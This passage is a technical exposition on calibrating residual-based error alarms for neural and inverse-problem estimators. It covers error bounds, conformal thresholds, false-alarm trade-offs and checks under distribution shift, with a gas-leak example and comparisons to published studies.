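With the altered readings, the limit in part 3 is 0.14/0.1 = 1.4, which equals the error of (11, 9). Part 4 applies to the estimate (10.5, 9.5), which has a residual of 0.07. Moving it to (11, 9) removes the residual but doubles the error, so reducing the residual is an unreliable way to repair an estimate.

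The theorem matters in practice only if the floor is large. In Jabbary and Ghanavati's 200 airfoil reference solutions, the residual had a mean of 0.192 and a median of 0.133, compared with zero for a uniform stream. Including the wall and outer-edge penalties raised the uniform stream's score to 0.073, still well below the reference solutions' 0.187. Giving the wall term more weight can't reverse the order, because the uniform stream also violates the wall condition less. A finer grid and a more complete formula would probably lower the floor, but the test included neither.

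One of their trained estimators produced fields with a lower residual than the reference solution in 160 of the 200 cases. Choosing the field with the lower residual would therefore have been wrong 80% of the time. They describe these predictions as over-smoothed, and smoothing a field shrinks its derivatives. The seismic estimator whose average residual was below its forward network's own error is a similar case.

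### Why large errors are easier to rank

Choosing between two answers to one problem is different from ranking many predictions by their likely error. The squared length of the residual is approximately

‖r‖² ≈ ‖r*‖² + 2 r*·Le + ‖Le‖²

When the error is large, the last term dominates, and in any given direction the residual grows in proportion to the error. When the error is small, the floor dominates, and the middle term can make the residual rise or fall as the error grows.

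In the leak example, noise that is unrelated to the error makes the middle term average zero. The score S then averages 3 + (‖Le‖/0.1)², which gives these values:

| Length of error | Average score if both leaks are too high | Average score if one is too high and the other too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 14,028 | 28 |

The score of a correct answer has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the check can't reliably distinguish an error of 0.05 from no error. If the estimates for both leaks are too high, it easily distinguishes an error of 0.5 from one of 0.05. Direction still matters for large errors. An error of 5 that shifts strength from one leak to the other scores lower than an error of 0.5 that raises both. Even with no floor, the residual is certain to rank two errors correctly only if one is more than 24 times the other, where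 24 is the condition number, σ_max/σ_min. In practice, ranking works better if an estimator tends to make errors in similar directions.

Jabbary and Ghanavati found that the residual ranked wing-flow predictions by error, though imperfectly. They attribute this to Le dominating the floor when predictions are far from the truth. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because in 160 of the 200 cases in their test, the prediction's residual was smaller than the floor. The error in those cases can have changed the residual by at most twice the floor, so the floor was not negligible.

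Some of the ranking may instead come from differences between the cases. Flows with sharp features would tend to have both a high floor and large prediction errors. A residual that partly measures the difficulty of a case can still help flag bad predictions, but it can't be relied on to pick the better of two predictions for the same wing.

### Classical error bounds

Numerical analysts have long estimated the error of a finished simulation from its residual, a practice called a posteriori error estimation. In *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) applied it to physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to make an equation's residual small. Their theory also covers other approximations to the same equations.

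Take a linear equation ∂u/∂t = Ku, such as the one for heat flow. A prediction û satisfies it only up to a residual R, so ∂û/∂t = Kû + R. Subtracting the two equations gives

∂e/∂t = Ke + R

The error therefore evolves by the same law as the solution, and the residual adds to it at every moment. Suppose the equation can multiply a disturbance by at most Me^{ωt} over a time t. Adding up the contributions gives a bound on the error at time t:

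‖e(t)‖ ≤ Me^{ωt} ‖e(0)‖ + ∫₀ᵗ Me^{ω(t−s)} ‖R(s)‖ ds

The user can compute e(0), because the problem specifies the starting state. If the prediction also violates the boundary conditions, the bound needs another term. M and ω are stability constants that play the same role as 1/σ_min in the leak example. In heat flow, disturbances fade, so ω is negative. Including this decay in the bound made it 2.25 times tighter at the end of Hillebrecht and Unger's heat test.

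The bound can be very loose. For a decaying vortex flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, it was about 100 times the true error. An alarm based on it would reject any prediction whose true error exceeded about a hundredth of the tolerance. The bound was also not guaranteed to hold in this case, because the theory is for linear equations and the network conserved mass only approximately.

How close the bound is to the error also depends on how the user measures the error. For the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes a kind of wave, Hillebrecht and Unger first measured the error in the wave and its rate of change. The bound was initially about 100 times too large. When they used a measure that also included the wave's slope, the same network's error was within 10% of the bound. The difference came from M, which was 1 with the second measure and at least 164 with the first. They estimated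 164 by simulating random disturbances, which gives only a lower limit for M, but a guaranteed bound requires an upper limit.

In a follow-up, *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2025) estimated the constants from a series of finer and finer grids. This let them study slow viscous flow around a cylinder, where no formula for the constants was available. The resulting bound stayed above the error measured against a conventional simulation. In their heat-flow test, leaving out the boundary terms led to a substantial underestimate of the error.

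Estimators that infer causes need a similar condition. Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, gives the bound

‖e‖ ≤ C (r_data + r_eq + r_bc + δ)^p

Here the three residuals are the sizes of the mismatches with the data, the equations and the boundary conditions, and δ is the largest possible size of the noise. The leak problem has C = 1/σ_min = 10 and p = 1, which reproduces the upper limit of 5 for the estimate (12, 8). In harder problems p is below 1. If p = 0.5, reducing the total inside the brackets by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of 10. The inequality also holds only for estimates in a specified set, such as smooth fields with values in a given range, and it needs a proof for each type of problem.

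### Bounding the error in one quantity

In their survey *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation*, Becker and Rannacher (2001) objected that the stability constants in such bounds are usually unknown, and that a limit on the total error often gives no useful limit on the quantity an engineer cares about, such as drag. They recommend weighting each local residual by its effect on that quantity. The weights come from solving a linear problem called the adjoint problem.

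The leak example needs only a small adjoint calculation. Let c·x be the quantity of interest, so c = (1, 1) gives the total emissions and c = (1, −1) gives the difference between the leaks. Find weights z that satisfy Aᵀz = c. Because r = r* − Ae, the error in the quantity is

c·e = −z·r + z·r*

The user can compute −z·r, but noise makes the remaining term uncertain. When several sets of weights z satisfy the equation, the shortest one minimizes this uncertainty.

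For the total, the weights are about (0.34, 0.34, 0.36) and the uncertainty is 0.06. For the estimate (8, 8), they give an error of −4.03, and the true error is −4. For the difference, the weights are (10, −10, 0) and the uncertainty rises to 1.4. For the estimate (12, 8), they give an error of 4, which matches the true error exactly only by luck. That is 2.8 standard deviations from zero, so the weighted residual gives a fairly strong warning about an estimate that passed the plain-length check. An operator who reports the site's total emissions can rely on the check much more than one who needs to know which tank is leaking.

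Rannacher, in *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, applies the method to the drag on a cylinder in a steady flow. The error in the drag is approximately the sum, over all mesh cells, of each local residual times its weight. The approximation neglects a remainder that is cubic in the errors of the flow and adjoint solutions. Finding the weights takes one linear solve, which requires less computation than the nonlinear flow calculation but could still take much longer than a trained estimator's prediction.

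A second neural network could supply the weights faster. *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS* uses one, and the 2026 paper calls the resulting estimate "highly heuristic" because the second network's own error is unknown. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) instead estimates the whole error field by solving the residual equation linearised around the prediction, again neglecting the second-order remainder.

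### Assumptions that fail in practice

An error bound needs the residual everywhere, but software evaluates it at a finite number of points. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives an example in which a network's output matches every sampled point but oscillates more and more steeply between them, so making the sampled residual small does not bring the output closer to the solution. The paper's remedy includes limiting how steep the output can be. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) also states that a small residual at sampled points guarantees nothing without further assumptions about stability and sampling.

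The linear expansion is also least accurate for large errors, which matter most. It is accurate for small errors, but the floor tends to hide them. After a distribution shift, the estimate may be so far from the truth that L, computed at the estimate, no longer converts the residual into an error correctly. The residual may still be large enough to flag the estimate as unreliable, but the size of the error remains uncertain.

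An upper bound on the error can also raise a false alarm. Hillebrecht and Unger point out that their method gives no lower limit on the true error, so the bound may be large even when the prediction is accurate. The user must also choose a measure of error that suits the equation, as the Klein–Gordon test showed. *From Theory to Application* (2025), an introduction to networks that learn to solve equations, states that this requirement applies to residual-based indicators in general.

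The classical bounds also assume that the exact solution has zero residual. On a coarse grid with simplified physics, the exact solution has a nonzero residual, called the floor, which a valid bound must also allow for. The floor of a new case is unknown because computing it requires the correct field. Jabbary and Ghanavati therefore use the residual only to rank predictions, and get their error limits from conformal calibration on cases with known answers.

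## Setting the alarm threshold

The provisional threshold of 0.35 in the leak example was twice the typical length of the noise, but the factor of two was arbitrary. A threshold should have a known false alarm rate, the share of acceptable estimates it flags. A user who knows the noise distribution can calculate such a threshold. A user with past cases can set the threshold from the scores of those cases, and one who also knows which past estimates were bad can weigh missed errors against false alarms.

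### Calculating a threshold from the noise

If the estimate is exactly right and the noise is Gaussian, the score S = rᵀΣ⁻¹r follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are readings. With three sensors, 5% of such scores exceed 7.81. The provisional threshold corresponds to a score of (0.35/0.1)² = 12.25, which 0.7% of such scores exceed. The estimate (12, 8) scores 11, so it triggers an alarm at the 5% threshold but not at the provisional one.

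A fixed factor of two also becomes far too lenient as the number of sensors grows. With 100 sensors, a residual of twice the typical length has a score of 400. Scores for correct estimates average 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so an estimate could be badly wrong and still pass. The 5% threshold is a score of 124, which corresponds to a residual of 1.12 times the typical length.

Engineers often use informal threshold rules derived from Morozov's discrepancy principle, which matches the length of the residual to the noise level. Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, tried such rules on three problems, including slow viscous flow and the movement of an ice stream. The rules accepted models that gave materially wrong answers. A properly calibrated chi-squared test can detect some of these failures.

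The value 7.81 assumes that the estimate does not depend on the noise in the readings, but a least-squares fit does, because it picks the leak strengths that minimize S. *Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting* (2012) explains that each fitted unknown removes one degree of freedom, which is why a straight line through two points always has a chi-squared of zero. Fitting two leaks to three sensors leaves one degree of freedom, so the 5% threshold drops to 3.84. The best fit to the readings in the example scores 2.7 and passes. Applying 7.81 to such fits would cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% but miss more errors.

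A trained estimator need not match either case, because it receives the noisy readings and its answer partly follows the noise, but it does not minimise S. Even for conventional nonlinear fits, Andrae and colleagues conclude that the number of degrees of freedom can be anywhere from zero to one less than the number of data points, and they know of no reliable way to estimate it. *Beetroots* (2025), which maps physical conditions in the Orion region from telescope data, notes the same difficulty and adds that the chi-squared rule applies only to Gaussian noise.

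A trained estimator also makes errors too small to matter. Suppose it overestimates the strength of both leaks by 0.07, when each true strength is 10. The total error has length 0.1 and adds 5.6 to the average score. If the error is unrelated to the noise, a threshold of 7.81 flags this usable estimate 49% of the time.

The user should therefore check the threshold by drawing realistic leak strengths, simulating noisy readings, running the estimator on them and finding the score that 5% of the acceptable estimates exceed. Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, set a threshold in a similar way for a test of whether a heat-diffusion model uses the right equation. The procedure simulated 2,000 data sets from the fitted model and took the 95th percentile of the test score, separately for each regime. The test kept to its planned false alarm rate, but its calibration failed when the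 noise was correlated, so a simulated threshold is reliable only if the noise model is accurate.

### How much the threshold misses

The same theory gives the detection rate. For an error e that is unrelated to the noise, S follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, whose extra parameter is λ = ‖Le‖²/σ². This is the squared change in the readings, measured in noise standard deviations. An error of length 1 that moves strength from one leak to the other has λ = 1. Its detection rate is a weighted average of ordinary chi-squared probabilities, with weights from a Poisson distribution of mean λ/2:

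P(S > 7.81) = 0.607 × 0.050 + 0.303 × 0.167 + 0.076 × 0.349 + 0.013 × 0.553 + … = 0.116

The check flags estimates with this error only 11.6% of the time, compared with 5% for correct estimates. Flagging them 80% of the time requires λ = 10.9, which means an error of length 3.3. If the error raises both leaks equally, a length of 0.14 is enough.

Repeated measurements help because λ grows in proportion to their number. If the leaks are steady and the noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging 11 readings per sensor raises the detection rate for the unit error from 11.6% to 80%. *Model-family selection and recovery-gate design in generator-based noise tomography* (2026) uses this relation to plan experiments that characterise the noise in a device before any measurements are scheduled. In its two examples, the wrong noise model shifted the fitted angles by 47% and 25% but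 differed from the data by only 0.42% and 0.59% of the signal, mismatches so small that detecting them takes many repetitions.

### Taking a threshold from past cases

When the residual floor includes coarse grids and simplified physics, no standard formula describes the scores of correct estimates. The user can instead collect a calibration set, which consists of cases kept out of training, and rank their scores. Conformal calibration is a rule for choosing the rank. For n calibration cases and a false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

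k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 cases and α = 5%, k is 190. The check flags a new case if its score exceeds the 190th smallest.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the condition that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, derive it from ranks, and the argument is short:

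1. Put the new score together with the 199 calibration scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200.
2. The new score exceeds the 190th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 191 or higher.
3. Ten of the 200 ranks satisfy this, so the probability is 10/200 = 5%. Ties can only lower it.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, the quality of the estimator or the accuracy of the physics, but it does require enough cases. With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than n and no finite threshold gives a 5% rate. A 1% rate requires at least 99 cases.

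The cases must also be independent and representative of those the alarm will check. Scores on training data tend to be too low, which would set the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms. Simulated cases can have the same effect if they omit errors in the physical model that affect real cases. Readings taken a minute apart are more alike than readings taken a month apart, so 199 readings from one afternoon provide far less information than 199 independent cases.

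Bad estimates in the calibration set have the opposite effect. The 5% rate applies to new cases like those in the set, so it is the false alarm rate for acceptable estimates only if the set contains only acceptable estimates. Suppose that six of the 199 estimates are bad and have the six highest scores. The 190th smallest score is then the 190th of 193 good ones, so the check flags only 4/194, or 2%, of good estimates and is less sensitive than the user intended. Removing the bad cases requires ground truth or a slower method that can stand in for it.

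The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the user might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that an average may not satisfy someone who has one set and will use it for years. If the scores are independent, the true false alarm rate for a set of 199 cases has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a particular threshold could easily flag 3% or 7% of acceptable estimates. With 1,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points. Bates and colleagues developed corrections that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets. A user who needs only one threshold can instead set it at a higher-ranked score. With 199 cases, using the 194th smallest score keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for 94% of calibration sets. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 3%, but it also misses more errors.

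### Calibrating without ground truth

Gopakumar and colleagues apply conformal calibration directly to equation residuals. The user runs the estimator on a range of inputs, computes a residual score for each predicted field, and takes the threshold from the ranked scores. The calculation uses no reference solutions, so calibration cases require only the estimator's computing time. For a two-dimensional wave equation, the team used 1,000 starting states to calibrate and 100 more to test.

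The alarm threshold can be marginal or joint. The marginal version gives each grid cell its own threshold. If each cell exceeds its threshold 5% of the time, a typical prediction on a 64 × 64 grid would have about 200 of its 4,096 cells over the limit at any moment, so this version helps locate suspect cells but can't be used to decide whether to accept the whole field. The joint version scores a whole prediction by its largest scaled residual and sets one threshold for that score. Its limits are much wider than the marginal ones, by a factor of 50 for Burgers' equation. Gopakumar and colleagues propose using the joint version to reject predictions and send their starting states to a conventional solver.

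Flow problems have several equations and therefore several residuals. If the check fires when either of two residuals exceeds its own 5% limit, the total alarm rate can be as high as 10%. A limit of 2.5% for each keeps the total at or below 5%.

The guarantee is that a new prediction's residual will fall within the usual range for this estimator with probability at least 95%. It does not bound the prediction's error. A poor estimator also meets the guarantee, because its large residuals produce a high threshold. In a test with one good and one bad model of the same equation, both achieved the guaranteed coverage, and only the width of the limits differed. The method flags about 5% of predictions, regardless of whether all or none of them are accurate.

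Tests on shifted starting states show how little coverage reveals about accuracy:

| Equations | Growth in error on shifted inputs | Coverage on usual inputs | Coverage on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 138-fold | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Fluid flow | 35-fold | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Magnetised plasma | 21-fold | 95.5% | 95.7% |

Recalibrating on the shifted inputs would produce this pattern automatically, because it resets the threshold to match the new residuals. If the threshold stayed fixed, the residuals barely changed despite a large rise in error. Either way, the 95% coverage did not reveal the rise in error. A user who recalibrates without ground truth should at least record how far the threshold has moved.

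### Intervals that widen with the residual

Making a claim about the error requires cases with known answers. In *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Yu, Ho and Wang (2025) say that residuals give no statistically meaningful bound on the true error, so they calibrate their intervals on labelled data.

Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, combines labels with the residual in a method called Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction. For each calibration case with true value y, prediction f and equation residual R, the score is

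s = |y − f| / (1 + c|R|)

where the user chooses the constant c. The conformal rule gives a threshold q for these scores, and the interval for a new case is f ± q(1 + c|R|). It is wider where the prediction violates the physics. The proof is the same rank argument, applied to a different score.

This also gives a way to set an alarm in physical units. If the largest tolerable error is τ, the user can flag a prediction when the half-width of its interval exceeds τ, which happens when

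|R| > (τ/q − 1)/c

For example, with q = 0.5, c = 1 and τ = 1.5, the alarm fires when |R| exceeds 2. The 90% or 95% coverage still applies to all cases together. Coverage among the unflagged cases alone may be lower, so the user should measure it separately.

Chin calibrated on 200 labelled cases and tested on 300. For water seeping through porous ground, the intervals covered the true answer about 90% of the time, as intended. With c = 1, their widths varied by 21% around the mean, and they were 4% wider on average than intervals of constant width. With c = 5, their widths varied by 64%, and they were 31% wider on average. The extra width is worthwhile only if large residuals accompany large errors. In a heat-conduction test, larger residuals accompanied smaller errors, so the method widened the intervals where the predictions were better. Coverage was still 91%, because the guarantee holds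 on average even when the residual is misleading. A user should check the correlation between residual and error on the labelled cases before relying on the widths.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose an estimator handles 10,000 cases and 1% of its estimates are bad. A check that catches 80% of the bad estimates and flags 5% of the good ones will raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

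- Of the 100 bad estimates, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,900 good estimates, it flags 495.

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are real. An alarm still raises the probability of a bad estimate from 1% to 14%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.2%. If 10% of the estimates were bad, there would be 800 real alarms and 450 false ones, so 64% would be real. An alarm is therefore more likely to be real when the user already has reason to think that the estimator is performing poorly.

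Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. If an alarm triggers a slow simulation that takes an hour, they waste 495 hours. If a missed leak leads to an explosion, that may be a bargain. With some labelled cases, the user can estimate the total cost of each possible threshold t:

cost(t) = C_miss × (bad estimates with S ≤ t) + C_false × (good estimates with S > t)

and pick the threshold with the lowest total. At that point, lowering the threshold a little more would add as much in false alarms as it saved in misses.

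The rates of 80% and 5% arise in the leak example if every bad estimate has an error of length 3.3 that shifts strength between the leaks, and every good estimate is exact. The table shows the results of other thresholds on the same 10,000 cases, counting each false alarm as a loss of one unit.

| Threshold | False alarms | Bad estimates missed | Share of alarms that are real | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
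|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 990 | 12 | 8% | 1,110 | 1,590 |
| 7.81 | 495 | 20 | 14% | 695 | 1,495 |
| 11.34 | 99 | 41 | 37% | 509 | 2,149 |
| 16.27 | 10 | 68 | 76% | 690 | 3,410 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the best of these thresholds is 11.34, which has a false alarm rate of 1%. If it is 50 times as bad, the best is 7.81, which has the conventional rate of 5%.

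It is hard to find enough bad cases. If 1% of estimates are bad, a set of 200 labelled estimates contains about two bad ones. Even if the check catches both, the result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 22%. The user can add simulated failures, but must weight them by how often failures occur in practice. Otherwise, a test set in which half the estimates are bad would make the alarm look much more trustworthy than it is.

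### What survives a distribution shift

After a distribution shift, a score above the threshold is still higher than about 95% of the calibration scores, so an alarm remains good evidence that the new case differs from most calibration cases. However, the high score may come from a higher residual floor rather than a worse estimate.

The conformal guarantee on the false alarm rate no longer holds, so the rate can rise if correct answers now have larger residuals. The guarantee never covered the miss rate, which rises if the new errors barely affect the readings.

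Chin gives a bound on the loss of coverage. If the calibration and new cases have distributions P and Q, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. With α = 5% and d = 0.2, coverage could be as low as 75%. The same reasoning lets a false alarm rate of 5% rise to 25%. The bound is useful for understanding the problem, but a user rarely knows d, because it involves the true answers as well as the inputs.

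Comparing the inputs alone can miss errors. An earlier version of Chin's paper used a bound based only on inputs, and Chin withdrew it after finding a counterexample. For example, suppose two models run in sequence, and the first should return its input unchanged. Its inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. If it returns 3 − x instead, its outputs are also spread evenly between 1 and 2, so a histogram of the second model's inputs shows no shift. Yet the coverage of the final answer can be zero, because almost every value is paired with the wrong true answer.

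Chin also measured the effect in a simulated chain of three models, for electromagnetic fields, heat and mechanical deformation. The deformation model's intervals covered the truth 84.9% of the time when it received the true temperatures, but only 26.7% of the time when it received the heat model's predictions. In an earlier test, random noise of the same overall size had lowered coverage by only 5.7 points. Errors from a real model form patterns across the field, and random noise did not reproduce their effect. Stress tests with artificial noise can therefore make a threshold look more robust than it is.

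Jabbary and Ghanavati likewise state that the formal guarantee no longer holds once exchangeability fails, although they did measure coverage on shifted wing flows. Without ground truth, the user can still monitor the share of cases that the check flags. A jump from 5% to 20% shows that something has changed, but the errors can also change while the share stays at 5%. To restore the guarantee, the user needs new calibration cases from the new conditions. Withheld measurements, such as spare seismic shots, could substitute for ground truth in those cases.

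### Separate thresholds for different conditions

A single threshold can have the right false alarm rate overall but too high a rate in some conditions and too low a rate in others. Suppose 10% of the cases at a gas site come from gusty weather, when the wind model is poor and even correct estimates have large residuals. If the highest scores all come from gusty cases, a threshold set for a 5% overall false alarm rate flags half of the gusty cases and none of the calm ones. The operator then gets many false alarms in gusty weather, and the check is less likely to catch bad estimates in calm weather.

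Calibrating calm and gusty cases separately restores the 5% rate in each. The user should define the groups by quantities known in advance, such as wind speed or the number of working sensors, and fix them before looking at the scores, because choosing them afterwards to make the alarm rates look good would break the guarantee. Each group needs its own calibration set, and with 99 cases in that set, the actual false alarm rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. A few broad groups are therefore usually better than many narrow ones.

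Rescaling the score, as with the wing-flow residuals, can reduce the need for groups. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) takes a quantity that should average to zero over a flow and divides the size of its average by its average size, so that a fixed tolerance does not penalise a solver merely for predicting a larger field. The chi-squared calculation for data residuals similarly adjusts for missing readings. If one of the three gas sensors fails, the threshold that a correct estimate exceeds 5% of the time drops from 7.81 to 5.99.

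### Alarms on batches and repeated checks

An operator can check whether the estimator is failing on a whole batch by counting the alarms, even if no single case is conclusive. In a batch of 100 good estimates, a 5% threshold flags five on average. All 100 cases share that threshold, which may be too low by chance. With 199 calibration cases, the probability of ten or more false alarms is therefore 6.0%, compared with 2.8% if each case had an independent 5% chance of an alarm. Requiring at least twelve alarms before judging the batch unreliable lowers the probability of wrongly flagging a good batch to 1.8%.

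Bates and colleagues proved that the same dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a common way to combine many test results into one. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. For very large batches, the rate approaches 50%.

If the aim is to pick out individual bad cases from a large batch, the user may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cases that are good. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this, and Bates and colleagues proved that it remains valid on average with a shared calibration set. It starts from a p-value for each case:

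p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

It then sorts the M p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/M, and flags the cases with the i smallest p-values. Here α is the chosen false discovery rate.

The procedure can need a large calibration set. For the 10,000 cases with 100 bad estimates, at a false discovery rate of 10%, 199 calibration cases would almost certainly be too few for the procedure to flag anything. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/200, and at least 500 cases would have to reach it before any were flagged, but only about 50 good estimates and at most 100 bad ones would do so. With 1,999 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,000, and only 50 cases have to reach it. About five good estimates would, so the procedure can flag cases if about 45 bad estimates score higher than every calibration case.

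Checking one estimate repeatedly raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Suppose an operator has estimated a steady leak and tests that estimate against fresh readings every day at a 5% false alarm rate. Even if the estimate is right, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%.

Kazlauskaite avoids this with an e-process, a running score that the user may inspect at any time. The score starts at 1. Each new residual r multiplies it by the ratio of two probabilities: that of seeing r if a particular error pattern μ is present, and that of seeing r from noise alone. For Gaussian noise the factor is

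exp[(2rμ − μ²) / 2σ²]

If there is only noise, the factors that multiply the score average exactly 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm that fires when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often the user checks it.

Since nobody knows the pattern in advance, Kazlauskaite averages the scores of 156 candidate patterns, made from 13 smooth shapes at 12 sizes each, some positive and some negative. The averaging delays the alarm only modestly. For a sine-shaped mismatch whose amplitude equals the noise's standard deviation, the logarithm of the matching candidate's score grows by about 0.25 per reading. That candidate alone is certain to trigger the alarm once the logarithm reaches ln(20 × 156) = 8.05, which takes roughly 32 readings. The guarantee requires the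 user to fix the estimate and the noise level before monitoring starts, and to use only readings that played no part in the estimate, so it does not cover an estimator that revises its answer with every new reading.

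## Testing the alarm on cases with known errors

A threshold set from good cases controls how often the alarm flags acceptable estimates. The user can't tell from it how many bad estimates the alarm will catch after conditions change, because that depends on the errors the estimator then makes. To measure this, the user has to run the alarm on cases from the changed conditions where the true errors are known, and compare its scores with those errors.

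### A test procedure

1. List the changes that the estimator could meet in use, and build cases with known true answers for each one.
2. Vary the size of each change, from none to well beyond what seems likely.
3. Fix the estimator, the score and the threshold. Run them on every case and record both the score and the true error.
4. Compare scores with errors separately for each kind and size of change.

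The true answers can come from a simulation, a slow conventional algorithm or a staged experiment such as a controlled gas release. The user can also train the estimator on part of an existing data set, such as the measurements taken at low wind speeds, and test it on the rest. At the gas site, the test cases might include stronger leaks than in training, a third leak, a noisier sensor and gusty wind. The test should also include changes that leave the estimates accurate, because they can reveal false alarms.

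Simulated cases need more realistic physics than the forward model used in the check. If the same steady-wind formula generates the readings and then checks the estimates, the residual floor contains only noise, so the check will look more sensitive than it would be at a real site.

The size of the fault matters as much as its kind. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, tested an audit for networks that learn to satisfy a given equation. A network trained on an equation with a wrong coefficient can satisfy that equation well and still be wrong. When the residual has the form A − νB, the audit recovers the coefficient from the finished network as ν̂ = AᵀB/BᵀB and tests whether it differs from the intended one. For Burgers' equation, a test with only 2% faults would have made the audit look perfect, because it flagged every network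 whose coefficient was 2% off. When the coefficient was 1% off, it flagged only two thirds of the networks, even after they had trained to convergence.

The audit also flagged 3 of 300 correct networks, an observed false alarm rate of 1%. This result is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.9%.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) likewise measured false alarms and detections for a check that triggers a correction when the data don't fit the assumed model. Small amounts of contamination did not trigger the correction. Plotting detection rate against fault size shows which sizes a check tends to miss, so the user can judge whether the undetected errors are small enough to tolerate.

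### Three measures of performance

The first measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n cases by score and again by true error, and let d be the difference between a case's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The first measure is the rank correlation between the alarm score and the known error. It is 1 if the two put the cases in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The second measure is the AUROC for detecting the worst cases, for instance the 10% with the largest errors.

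The third is the average error that remains after rejecting a fixed share of cases with the highest scores. It needs a comparison with the best possible result, which comes from rejecting the cases with the largest true errors:

share of possible improvement = (E_all − E_kept) / (E_all − E_best)

Here E_all is the average error over all cases, E_kept is the average error after rejecting cases by score, and E_best is the average error after rejecting cases by true error. Rejecting cases at random gives a result of about zero.

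The measures can disagree. Suppose nine estimates at the gas site overestimate both leaks equally, with errors of length 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A tenth attributes some of one leak's strength to the other, with an error of length 3. Its average score is 12, while the other nine range from 8.6 to 457, so the estimate with the largest error has the second-lowest score.

The check is far worse than chance at identifying the worst estimate (AUROC 0.11), although the rank correlation is still 0.56, which alone might suggest a useful alarm. Rejecting the estimate with the highest score lowers the average error from 0.75 to 0.73. Rejecting the worst estimate would lower it to 0.50, so the check achieves 7% of the possible improvement.

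A user with a fixed error tolerance should also count the estimates whose errors exceed it. If the set is very accurate, even the worst tenth may be within tolerance. After a severe shift, most of the other nine tenths may exceed it too.

Small test sets give uncertain results, since a set of 200 cases has only 20 in its worst tenth. Bootstrapping gives a range for each measure by recomputing it on thousands of random samples, each made of 200 cases drawn from the set with repeats allowed. This range reflects variation from the choice of test cases but not from the randomness of training, so the user should also train the estimator several times and test each version.

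### Shifted inputs and bad estimates

Some tests label every shifted input as bad and every ordinary one as good, so they measure how well the alarm detects the shift rather than errors.

Suppose a test has 100 ordinary cases, 5 with bad estimates, and 100 shifted cases, 15 with bad estimates. A detector that flags every shifted case and no ordinary one has an AUROC of 1 for detecting the shift. It catches 15 of the 20 bad estimates but also flags 85 of the 180 good ones, so its AUROC for detecting bad estimates is only 0.64. It gives every shifted case the same score, so it can't help the user decide which of those estimates to keep.

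The AUROC of 0.64 comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. A pooled figure can look good even if the score does not rank cases by error within any group, so the procedure compares scores with errors separately for each kind and size of change.

### An early test on image recovery

Huang and colleagues used this kind of label when they tested their repeated cycles on a network that sharpens blurred photographs. They took 900 sharp images of nine scenes, kept one scene for testing, and blurred the images with randomly generated motion. They corrupted some of the inputs with Gaussian noise. They counted an input as bad if its noise level was 0.01 or more, because below that level the network's outputs looked almost the same as those from noiseless inputs.

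Five cycles gave five measurements for each image: the first mismatch, two uncertainty terms and two bias terms. Huang and colleagues trained a small decision-tree classifier on about 1,000 ordinary and 1,200 corrupted examples to separate good inputs from bad ones. They tested it on Gaussian noise and on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white and was not in the training data. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

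| Classifier | Accuracy on Gaussian noise | Accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with all five cycle measurements | 0.850 | 0.980 |
| Decision trees with the first mismatch only | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, applied to the sharpened image | 0.845 | 0.845 |

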